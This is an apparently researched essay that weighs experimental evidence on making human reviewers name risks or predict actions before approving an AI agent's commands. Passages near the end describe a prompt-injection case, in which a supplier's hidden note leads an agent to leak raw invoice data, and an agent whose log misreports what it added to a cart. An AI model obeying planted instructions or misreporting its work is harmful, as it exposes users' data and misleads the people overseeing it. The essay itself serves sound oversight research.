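Hazard prediction training, or KYT (from *kiken yochi*, "danger prediction"), is a short meeting in which a crew studies a picture of a job, or the job itself, before starting work. It usually has four rounds. In the first, crew members name each danger they see, with its cause and likely injury, such as "the ladder is standing on gravel, so it slips when he leans over, and he falls". They then pick the most serious dangers, suggest precautions, and agree on which ones to follow.

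In MHLW's guide, the crew then points at the agreed check items and chants them together, as a promise to carry them out. During the job, workers point and call at the danger points. So someone who said in the morning that the ladder might slip should point at its feet in the afternoon and call out that they are secure. But the guide gives no evidence that naming dangers prevents accidents. The only experiment it cites is the button-pressing one, in which nobody named a danger.

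The premortem comes from the American psychologist Gary Klein. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise in which a team assumes that the project it is planning has failed, then explains why. Klein wanted to make it safe for people to admit their doubts. In a version for the US National Weather Service, based on *The Pre‐Mortem* (Klein, 2003), the leader looks into an imaginary crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure alone, the group shares them, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

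In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples. A team was developing software for planning air campaigns, and a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers then adopted a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

A premortem takes about an hour, and part of its value is social, since it lets people raise doubts without offending a manager. Someone answering a permission prompt alone has much less time and no manager present. But a short written prompt could still treat failure as certain. It could state that the command destroyed something important and have the reviewer write what that was, instead of asking whether the command could do harm.

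### Does assuming failure produce better reasons?

Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested this technique in 1989. According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good. Klein's article describes the same result as a 30 percent increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons", which is a much stronger claim.

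Later experiments often measured confidence instead. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Assuming the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task.

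Losing confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan is bad. Each of these experiments used a single plan, so neither can show whether a premortem helps people tell good plans from bad ones or just makes them more likely to reject any plan.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did examine the quality of the reasons, in an experiment that Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and more of the risks that planners had missed in the real project that the scenario was based on.

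This is the best evidence that assuming failure leads people to give better reasons as well as making them more pessimistic. But 101 people make only about 20 teams of that size, and spending 45 minutes on a plan as a team is very different from approving an agent's commands.

People may also name a good reason for failure and then not act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Participants imagined an outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Those who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success, but they also blamed more of the outcome on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to try to improve their results, such as by researching the question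 or updating their prediction.

A reviewer could easily do the same. "The connection might drop halfway through" is a real risk of deleting 48,210 customers, but it gives the reviewer nothing to look up and no reason to doubt the agent's choice of customers.

### Considering the opposite

Another approach is to ask people to imagine that the evidence pointed the other way. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People normally rate the study they agree with as better research and come away more convinced. Both effects persisted when participants were told to be fair and unbiased, but not when they were told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite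 result.

The successful instruction specified a comparison to make, while the unsuccessful one specified only an attitude to adopt. This may be why reminders to be careful do so little. But participants didn't have to write down an answer, and they had plenty of time to read about just two studies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction would still help a reviewer on the fiftieth permission prompt.

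Asking people for many counterarguments may raise their confidence instead of lowering it. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, found signs of this when they asked 227 students to rate their chances in a real exam on an 11-point scale. Some students first listed reasons why they might do well or badly. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed three ways to do badly gave an average rating of 6.9, compared with 8.2 for those who listed nothing. A few minutes before the exam, students who had to list 12 ways to do badly averaged 8.0, compared with 7.0 for those who listed nothing.

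Sanna and Schwarz attribute this to people noticing how hard the task is. Most students could not think of 12 reasons, and someone who struggles to find a tenth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. Each of these groups had only about a dozen students, so the rise from 7.0 to 8.0 could be due to chance. The students' study plans show the pattern more clearly. Four weeks ahead, those who listed 12 ways to fail were just as overoptimistic about their studying as those who listed nothing, while those who listed three were much more realistic.

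The same thing seems to happen when people look back. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was predictable all along. People who listed two ways an event could have turned out differently showed no significant hindsight bias, but listing ten made the bias worse.

One reason to be careful with these results is that *Nature* reported in 2012 that Sanna had resigned from the University of Michigan after another researcher questioned the data in some of his other work. The basic idea does not depend on his work, however. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and other colleagues, people who recalled 12 examples of their own assertiveness judged themselves less assertive than people who recalled six.

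A permission prompt should probably ask for one risk rather than five. How reviewers interpret difficulty in thinking of risks also matters. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, long lists did not backfire when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. A reviewer who can't think of anything wrong with the deletion command may decide that it is safe, or may realize that they don't know what else the database holds. The software could encourage reviewers to admit this by accepting "I don't know this system well enough" as an answer and passing the command to someone who does.

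### A checklist for doctors

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested questions like these as a forced response. The questions in their checklist, SLOW, were whether the doctor was sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students worked through ten written cases online, each designed to provoke a particular error in reasoning. Half the participants had to complete the checklist after each case before they could continue.

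Participants who used the checklist solved 2.8 of the ten cases on average, and those without it solved 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted 168 participants but got fewer than half that, because most of the 300 people who started gave up or left unusable answers. (They report the final number as 74, 76 and 78 in different places.) The margin of error still excludes the improvement they had planned for, which was probably about one case in ten, because it runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the checklist to 0.45 more.

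Participants with the checklist spent only about 11 seconds longer on each case, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield had already excluded participants who obviously rushed, but they still wonder whether the more conscientious ones who remained "simply rapidly clicked through the options". A checklist that people can finish in 11 seconds without rereading the case is close to passive approval.

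The researchers also interviewed 20 doctors and students, who thought aloud while solving the cases. Most used SLOW, and they generally liked it. Considering the opposite often led people who had made a mistake to add precautions, which made their plans for the patient safer even when the diagnosis was still wrong. A researcher was listening, which probably made it harder for participants to skip the thinking.

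### Naming the assumptions in an AI's plan

The experiment closest to reviewing an agent's work is by Ghosh and colleagues, who recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each person reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. The plan for a report on user reviews of an app was to emphasize the positives, although many users had complained about vanishing reminders and unreliable syncing. The plan for a summary of a council meeting left out the follow-up actions that the task required. The plan for a brief on new research into when Anne Frank died included unnecessary steps about her resilience and the importance of her diary.

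After a first rating of the work, participants did one of four things:

| Group | People | What they did before their final rating |
|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose a step and said what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

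Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, which the researchers used to measure overreliance.

The assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance and the what-if group had the highest. The difference between them was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The group with no forcing fell in between, and none of the three forcing groups differed significantly from it in overreliance or overall accuracy.

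The experiment shows that asking people to name assumptions worked better than asking a what-if question, but not that either was better than having them click "Proceed". Perhaps naming assumptions helped a little and the what-if question did a little harm. With 45 people in one group and 60 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. Answering both questions didn't reliably reduce overreliance either, although participants rated the combination most helpful.

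There is also a problem with the statistics. These tests treat every judgment as independent, but each person reviewed three plans with errors. One careless participant therefore counts three times, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Ghosh and colleagues addressed this with a second analysis, a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. It should have confirmed the main result, but as printed it contradicts it:

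| Group | Accuracy in the model, as printed | Accuracy if the model counted errors instead |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| No forcing | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

In the printed column, people who named assumptions did worse than people who did nothing. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as consistent with their main result. The most likely explanation is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. Reversing the numbers, as in the last column, puts the groups in exactly the same order as the simpler analysis. It would also resolve two other oddities. People were less accurate on tasks with planted errors in the simpler analysis but more accurate on them in the model, and open-minded thinkers did worse than everyone else in the model. The paper doesn't mention a coding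 mistake, so this is a guess.

Even if the model were reversed, the comparison with no forcing would remain unclear. In the appendix, the difference between the assumptions group and the group with no forcing is significant in one test (p = 0.002) but not in another (p = 0.33). The second test adjusts for multiple comparisons, but that should not raise the p-value so much. It also gives stronger evidence for the 9-point gap between the assumptions group and the group that answered both questions than for the 19-point gap between the assumptions group and the group with no forcing, although the two comparison groups were almost the same size. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong. Until someone reanalyzes the data, it seems best to rely on the simple comparisons and treat the benefit over no forcing as unproven.

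If naming assumptions is better than asking what-if, it may be because it is better suited to catching the errors. To answer the what-if question, reviewers pick the listed step that matters most and say what would happen if it failed. They can't pick a step that is missing from the list, and imagining that a bad step fails doesn't reveal that it is bad. In the customer-deletion example, a reviewer could correctly answer that the customers would stay in the database if the deletion failed. If asked what the agent had assumed, the same reviewer might write "that an old account is an inactive one" and see the mistake.

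Some of the options on the assumptions group's list came close to revealing the errors, which may also have helped the group. For the faulty step in the app report, one option was that highlighting positives "maintains team confidence and that is most important", and the other favored a balanced view. For the last step of the council summary, one option was that action items were not the focus for executives, which made it almost obvious that the plan had left them out. Participants saw these options only if they opened the right step, but on average they opened more than one step. The same AI model wrote the options and, on the researchers' instructions, the errors, so the options may have been unusually good hints.

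### When a named risk leads to a check

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they worked. One skimmed the draft of the app report and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions question led this participant to go back to one step of the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source document. Other participants also returned to the source while answering, including some who had barely looked at it before.

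In each of these cases, the person had somewhere to look for the answer. A reviewer who reads "Some of these customers may have ordered recently" can look up the dates of their last orders, but "data loss" or a dropped connection gives the reviewer nowhere to look. Naming a risk is therefore more likely to lead to a check when the description includes what the reviewer would find if the risk were real.

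Reviewers can't always check a risk in time. A reviewer may suspect that deleting customers also deletes something the company needs, but have nobody to ask until Monday. The doctors who thought aloud often made their plans safer without settling the diagnosis. Similarly, the reviewer could have the agent mark the customers as inactive instead of deleting them, or copy the records first. Hazard prediction training is also built around choosing a precaution, which the crew has to agree on before the meeting ends.

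A text box that asks only for a risk leaves all of this to the reviewer. The SLOW checklist did too. It did not change people's answers and barely changed how long they took. A better prompt might ask for one risk, then ask what the reviewer looked at to rule it out or what they changed because of it. None of these experiments tested that second question. Answering it would take longer, and reviewers could still make something up, but software can record whether they opened the customer list before typing that they had checked it.

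## Does predicting the right action first help?

A reviewer who agrees with an agent's proposal after seeing it may only be repeating the agent's mistake. If the reviewer predicts the right action before seeing the proposal, the mistake cannot influence that prediction. This benefit would remain even if predicting didn't make reviewers think any harder.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them wrong. Under passive approval, a reviewer approves 98 percent of the good commands and 86 percent of the wrong ones, about the share that Anthropic's testers let through. Of the 979 approved commands, 9 are wrong, so approval lowers the chance that a command is wrong only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

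Now suppose the reviewer predicts first, and the predictions match 90 percent of the good commands but only 20 percent of the wrong ones. Of the 893 commands that match, 2 are wrong, or about 0.2 percent. Of the 107 that don't match, 8 are wrong, or about one in 13. In general:

odds of a mistake after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreeing with a wrong command / chance of agreeing with a good one)

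The fraction is 0.86/0.98, or 0.88, for the approving click and 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for the prediction. If a reviewer would agree with any command, the fraction is 1 and the agreement carries no information.

The 20 percent is the important assumption, which means the reviewer and the agent seldom make the same mistake. They might well make the same one if the request was ambiguous, or if neither knew that deleting customers also deletes their invoices. If the predictions matched 70 percent of the wrong commands, the fraction would be 0.78, not much better than the click.

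There is good evidence that people answer less independently once they have seen an AI's answer. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm gave recommendations, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. If they had recorded their decisions before seeing the recommendations, those decisions would have been free of the algorithm's bias.

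People also admit ignorance less often when they have AI advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 percent. If a reviewer answers "I don't know" before the reveal, the company learns that somebody else should check the command. The same reviewer would probably just agree if asked after the reveal.

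### Hiding the first check

Japanese railways often have staff check work twice, and the second checker can sometimes see the first one's ticks or chalk marks. Masuda and colleagues, at the Railway Technical Research Institute, found that health organizations recommended independent double checks, in which the second checker can't see the first one's marks, but that hardly anyone had tested them. One earlier study rewrote a nursing checklist to make the checks independent and found no improvement, but it also changed other parts of the checklist.

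In one experiment, 209 students searched 12 screens of 160 Japanese characters for four particular characters, among many that looked similar. In four groups, either the same student or a different one then searched the screens again. The characters marked in the first search were still red for some of these students, while for others the software had turned them black again. A fifth group searched only once.

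All four kinds of double check left fewer missed characters than a single check. When one person did both searches, hiding the first set of marks reduced the misses further, to about the level that two people achieved. People who could see their own marks finished their second search faster than the students who searched only once. Masuda and colleagues could not tell whether these people trusted their earlier work or the red marks drew their eyes away from what they had missed.

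However, hiding the marks did not reliably help when two different people did the searches. An agent and its reviewer are also two different checkers, so this comparison is more relevant to predict-first review. But it involved only about 48 pairs of strangers, who had no particular reason to trust each other's work. A reviewer who has watched an agent succeed for months might rely on its answer much more, and hiding that answer might then make more difference.

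The scoring also made the hidden checks look better than they were. The software counted a character as missed only if both searches missed it, and counted a wrong mark only if both searches made it, so it resolved every disagreement between two independent searches correctly. In real work, somebody has to compare the two results and decide which is right. Masuda and colleagues warn that this takes effort and can introduce new mistakes.

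### Choosing what to take off the plate

Most research on forcing functions for AI users goes back to an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The experiment analyzed the answers of 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor from another list of about ten.

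A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace in each meal and explained its suggestions. It was right for three quarters of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, a mistake people could catch by looking at the picture.

Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion immediately, with or without a statement of how confident it was. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

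- In the "update" design, they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- In the "wait" design, they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.
- In the "on demand" design, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Each person did 12 scored meals with one design and 12 with another. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs for their main results:

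| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the two choices together, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be chance. Overall accuracy did not change reliably on either measure.

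If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but left total accuracy about the same, it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that people found the right ingredient on about 72 percent of those meals when they saw the suggestion immediately, and on about 67 percent with a forcing design. So forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. With those figures, forcing raises total accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, compared with a third in Fogliato's experiment. But the 5-point loss is a rough estimate, and the true loss could be zero.

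The experiment provides less evidence about answering first than its reputation suggests. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may have worked as well as answering first. Probably fewer than 50 people used each design, which is too few to rule out a fairly large difference.

People without any AI found the right ingredient on 49 percent of the meals that the AI got wrong, compared with 27 percent for people with forcing designs. Those who answered first were in the same position as people without AI until they saw the AI's answer, so about half of their first answers on these meals were probably right. Unless the update design did much better than the other two, many of them must then have abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. A review tool that records only the final decision would lose the correct predictions that could have exposed the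 AI's mistakes. It would be better to keep the prediction and treat a mismatch with the AI's action as a reason for another check, even if the reviewer now wants to approve.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, the first group improved significantly on both choices together, from 2 to 11 percent, while the second group's rise from 3 to 6 percent could be chance. Later papers, including *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, cite this result as evidence that forcing helps the first group more. But a significant improvement in only one group isn't good evidence that the groups differ, and on the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent.

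The evidence that people dislike forcing is also mixed. Buçinca told Communications of the ACM that participants disliked the interventions (*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*). Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their ratings of whether they would like to use the system often did not differ significantly, averaging 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the others.

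### Later experiments

Later results have been less encouraging. Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) had 373 people make decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, with recommendations from a biased AI. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias the AI introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* does not specify whether answering first was one of the three, so the result is better evidence that forcing does not always work than that predicting first does not work.

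The task may explain part of the difference from Buçinca's experiment. Someone who looks again at a picture of a meal can see the rice that the AI overlooked, but may find nothing that shows the AI to be wrong when thinking again about whether a patient will become violent. A reviewer can check many of an agent's actions by looking up the facts, as with the meals, but some require a forecast, such as whether an email to an angry customer will make things worse.

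*AI Watchdog* also reports its own experiment, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. People who got no warnings followed its slanted recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. Warnings at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 percent, which did not differ reliably from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing did harm. But the people who wrote responses had already seen the chatbot's advice, so their responses lacked the independence of a prediction made beforehand.

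There are few good tests of whether answering first helps, partly because researchers so often use it to measure how much people rely on AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called the judge-advisor system. A person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision, and the researchers compare the two answers. Everyone answers first, as in much of the recent radiology research, so these experiments can't show what people would have decided if they hadn't.

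### What the first answer is based on

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, varied when people saw an AI's view but had everyone give a first answer before seeing it. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Everyone rated the product again after the summary and after the reviews. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, independently of each other.

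On a five-point scale, the AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews moved attitudes about equally in either position, so the difference was not just because people give less weight to whatever they read second.

Everyone had recorded a rating before seeing the summary, so recording one was not enough to stop the summary from swaying them. The people who resisted had also read reviews. This suggests that a prediction made from the task description alone may do little to stop the agent's answer from swaying a reviewer. Someone who writes "maybe 6,000" without opening the database is like a shopper who has read only the seller's description. If the reviewer has already looked at a few customers' order dates, the agent's number will probably influence them less. Reviewing commands is quite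 different from taking a shopping survey, which used real Amazon summaries that the researchers edited to be positive or negative, but the point seems likely to carry over.

Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6 percent of cases, although the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27 percent. Asking reviewers whether the agent's proposal swayed them would therefore be unreliable.

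### Clinging to a first answer

The most common objection to predict-first review is that people will defend whatever they wrote down. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports data on this from 27 master's students. The students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after the explanation. The researchers told the students that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time.

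The students got 37.0 percent of the puzzles right by themselves and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

When the AI disagreed with them, students who had given the lowest confidence rating adopted its answer 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for those who had given the highest. More confident students were still less likely to switch when Cohen and colleagues controlled for whether the student's first answer and the AI's answer were correct. Accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, and some confident students kept their answers without good reason.

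The percentages that Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was wrong in about 98 of the 206 disagreements they analyzed, or nearly half. The students had been led to expect it to be wrong only a quarter of the time, so disagreement was a useful warning. But they didn't respond to the warning very well. They failed to reach the correct answer in 38 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right. That rose to 66 percent where the AI was wrong, either because they adopted its mistake or because their own answer was wrong too.

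This exploratory analysis shows that confident people resist advice. Because all 27 students answered first, it can't show that writing down an answer made them resist more.

Other research suggests the size of the disagreement matters. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often give less weight to advice the further it is from their first judgment, and people who overestimate their own performance rely too little on an accurate AI. Clinicians, however, have moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment.

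A reviewer who sticks to a prediction of 6,000 customers would correctly reject the command to delete 48,210, but a reviewer who had misremembered the size of the database would be just as likely to reject a correct command. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, as Buçinca's participants seem to have done by giving up too many good answers.

### When the reviewer knows less than the agent

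Some arithmetic shows how much harm reviewers can do by clinging to their own predictions, and why their accuracy matters. Suppose the agent is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and the reviewer's prediction is right in a fraction *r*, independently of whether the agent is right. When they disagree, the reviewer keeps the prediction in a fraction *k* of cases and otherwise accepts the agent's answer.

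The reviewer then corrects k × r × (1 − a) of the agent's mistakes and spoils k × (1 − r) × a of its good answers. The difference simplifies, which gives:

final accuracy = a + k × (r − a)

A reviewer who keeps their own predictions at random therefore raises total accuracy only if they are more accurate than the agent. To do better than this reviewer, someone equally accurate has to keep their right predictions more often than their wrong ones.

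The table shows this for 1,000 actions, of which the agent gets 900 right. The strong reviewer predicts correctly 80 percent of the time and the weak one 40 percent. The clinging reviewers keep half of the predictions that disagree with the agent, whether those predictions are right or wrong. The discerning reviewers keep 80 percent of the predictions that are right when the agent is wrong, but only 10 percent of those that are wrong when the agent is right.

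| Reviewer | Agent's mistakes corrected | Good actions spoiled | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Strong, clinging | 40 | 90 | 850 |
| Strong, discerning | 64 | 18 | 946 |
| Weak, clinging | 20 | 270 | 650 |
| Weak, discerning | 32 | 54 | 878 |

The strong reviewer loses 96 correct outcomes by clinging, which makes the result worse than approving everything. The weak reviewer makes it worse even when discerning, because 540 predictions conflict with a correct action and only 40 could correct a mistake. People in two studies were about as accurate as the weak reviewer. Cohen's students were right 37 percent of the time, and Buçinca's participants, without help, found the right ingredient on 42 percent of meals.

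Total accuracy is not always the right goal. If the only harm in spoiling a good action is a rejection that wastes a few minutes, the weak but discerning reviewer is worth having as long as one of the agent's mistakes does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection. For the weak reviewer who clings, the figure is 13.5 times. A deleted database would easily exceed that, but 270 needless rejections in 1,000 actions would probably lead a company to abandon the review.

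It may be easier for a company to make its current reviewers more discerning, by giving them a way to settle disagreements with the agent, than to choose better reviewers. Someone who expected 6,000 customers and sees 48,210 can query the database for the number of customers who have placed no orders since December 2021, instead of having to trust either their memory or the agent. Buçinca's and Cohen's participants could only look again at the same meal or puzzle.

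## Does the evidence carry over to AI agents?

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment in which people had to name a risk or make a prediction before approving an AI agent's actions. The case for using forced responses on permission prompts therefore rests on evidence from other settings.

Anthropic's tester study compared people clicking approve or reject with an automated check. No group had to answer a question before deciding, so the study shows how badly passive approval works but not whether a forced response would work better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of each action with automated review and with rules that users wrote in advance. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), about half of 129 students had to give written reasons for their decisions, but they were accepting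 or rejecting an AI's suggestions about their writing.

The experiment most like a permission prompt comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them malicious. They used one of four displays, none of which required an answer:

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
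|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

When everyone's decisions are pooled, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.3 with the first display to about 1.8 with the last. People became more willing to reject actions, but they also got better at telling good actions from bad ones, without having to write anything. A company that adds a question to a bare prompt should therefore find out whether showing more information would help as much.

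The improvement from the third display to the fourth could be due to chance. Malicious actions were also far more common than in real work, which may be why even the group with the short description caught 45 percent of them, compared with 13.6 percent for Anthropic's testers.

### More than one right action

An agent can often do a task correctly in many ways, whereas a train driver's sign shows one speed limit and a patient either has cancer or doesn't. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, one of whom complained that agents flip between "thousands of ways" of solving the same problem.

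This weakens predict-first review. In the earlier example of 1,000 commands, 10 of them wrong, predictions matched 90 percent of the good commands, and about one mismatch in 13 was a mistake. Suppose the agent often picks a different but equally good approach, so that predictions match only 40 percent of the good commands. Then 594 good commands and 8 wrong ones fail to match, and only about one mismatch in 75 is a mistake. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore mismatches.

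Asking about the effect of a command avoids some of this, but people may not have decided exactly what effect they want. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. Some participants also changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. A sincere prediction can therefore be out of date by the time the agent acts.

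Risk naming suffers less from this problem. Losing the invoices would be harmful whichever command deleted them.

### Commands that hide their effects

Unlike railway signals, commands aren't designed to be read at a glance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports examined in the paper, 31 involved approval prompts that didn't tell users enough to make an informed decision.

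Not knowing what a script does weakens risk naming most, because the reviewer can then write only that it might do something harmful. A reviewer can still predict what the installation should change, but the prediction is of little use if the next screen shows only the command. Both kinds of forced response would work better if the software first ran the script on a copy of the files and listed the ones it changed.

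A survey of 203 developers gives some support for showing reviewers what an agent changed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked the developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Those who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to do this for four of the types, including destructive commands. General carefulness doesn't easily explain the result, because 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. But the developers were reporting their own habits, and only 6 of the 76 links the study tested between review practices and approval were statistically reliable.

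### Harm spread over several actions

In a case from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

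Predict-first review could make things worse here, because a reviewer would predict that the agent should send the report to the auditor, and the agent's request would match. Risk naming has a somewhat better chance, because a reviewer who writes "the file might contain more than the totals" has a reason to open it. But it is hard to think of that risk without knowing how the agent made the file. In the experiment, the groups with the third and fourth displays each approved 7 of 30 actions whose violation depended on links across several steps.

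Reading an agent's whole history is rarely practical. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

### Descriptions written by the agent

The students in Skitka's flight experiments could compare the computer's advice with gauges they knew were reliable. A person reviewing an agent's work often has only the agent's own account. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked an agent for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

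A false description of the agent's action weakens both kinds of forced response. Reviewers who rely on it will name the risks of the action described, not the one the agent is about to take. A prediction is safer because the reviewer makes it before seeing the proposal, but a false description can still match the prediction. The agent may also have written the task summary that the reviewer used to make the prediction.

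Software can record what an agent does without relying on the agent's account. The paper with the invoice example presents a monitor that does this. In a test on 120 points at which an agent was about to break a rule, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer would be better off with this record than with the agent's summary, though a display that omits a violation and shows no uncertainty could also mislead.

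### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit" to them. Another developer said they usually had to trust the model when it used a library they didn't know.

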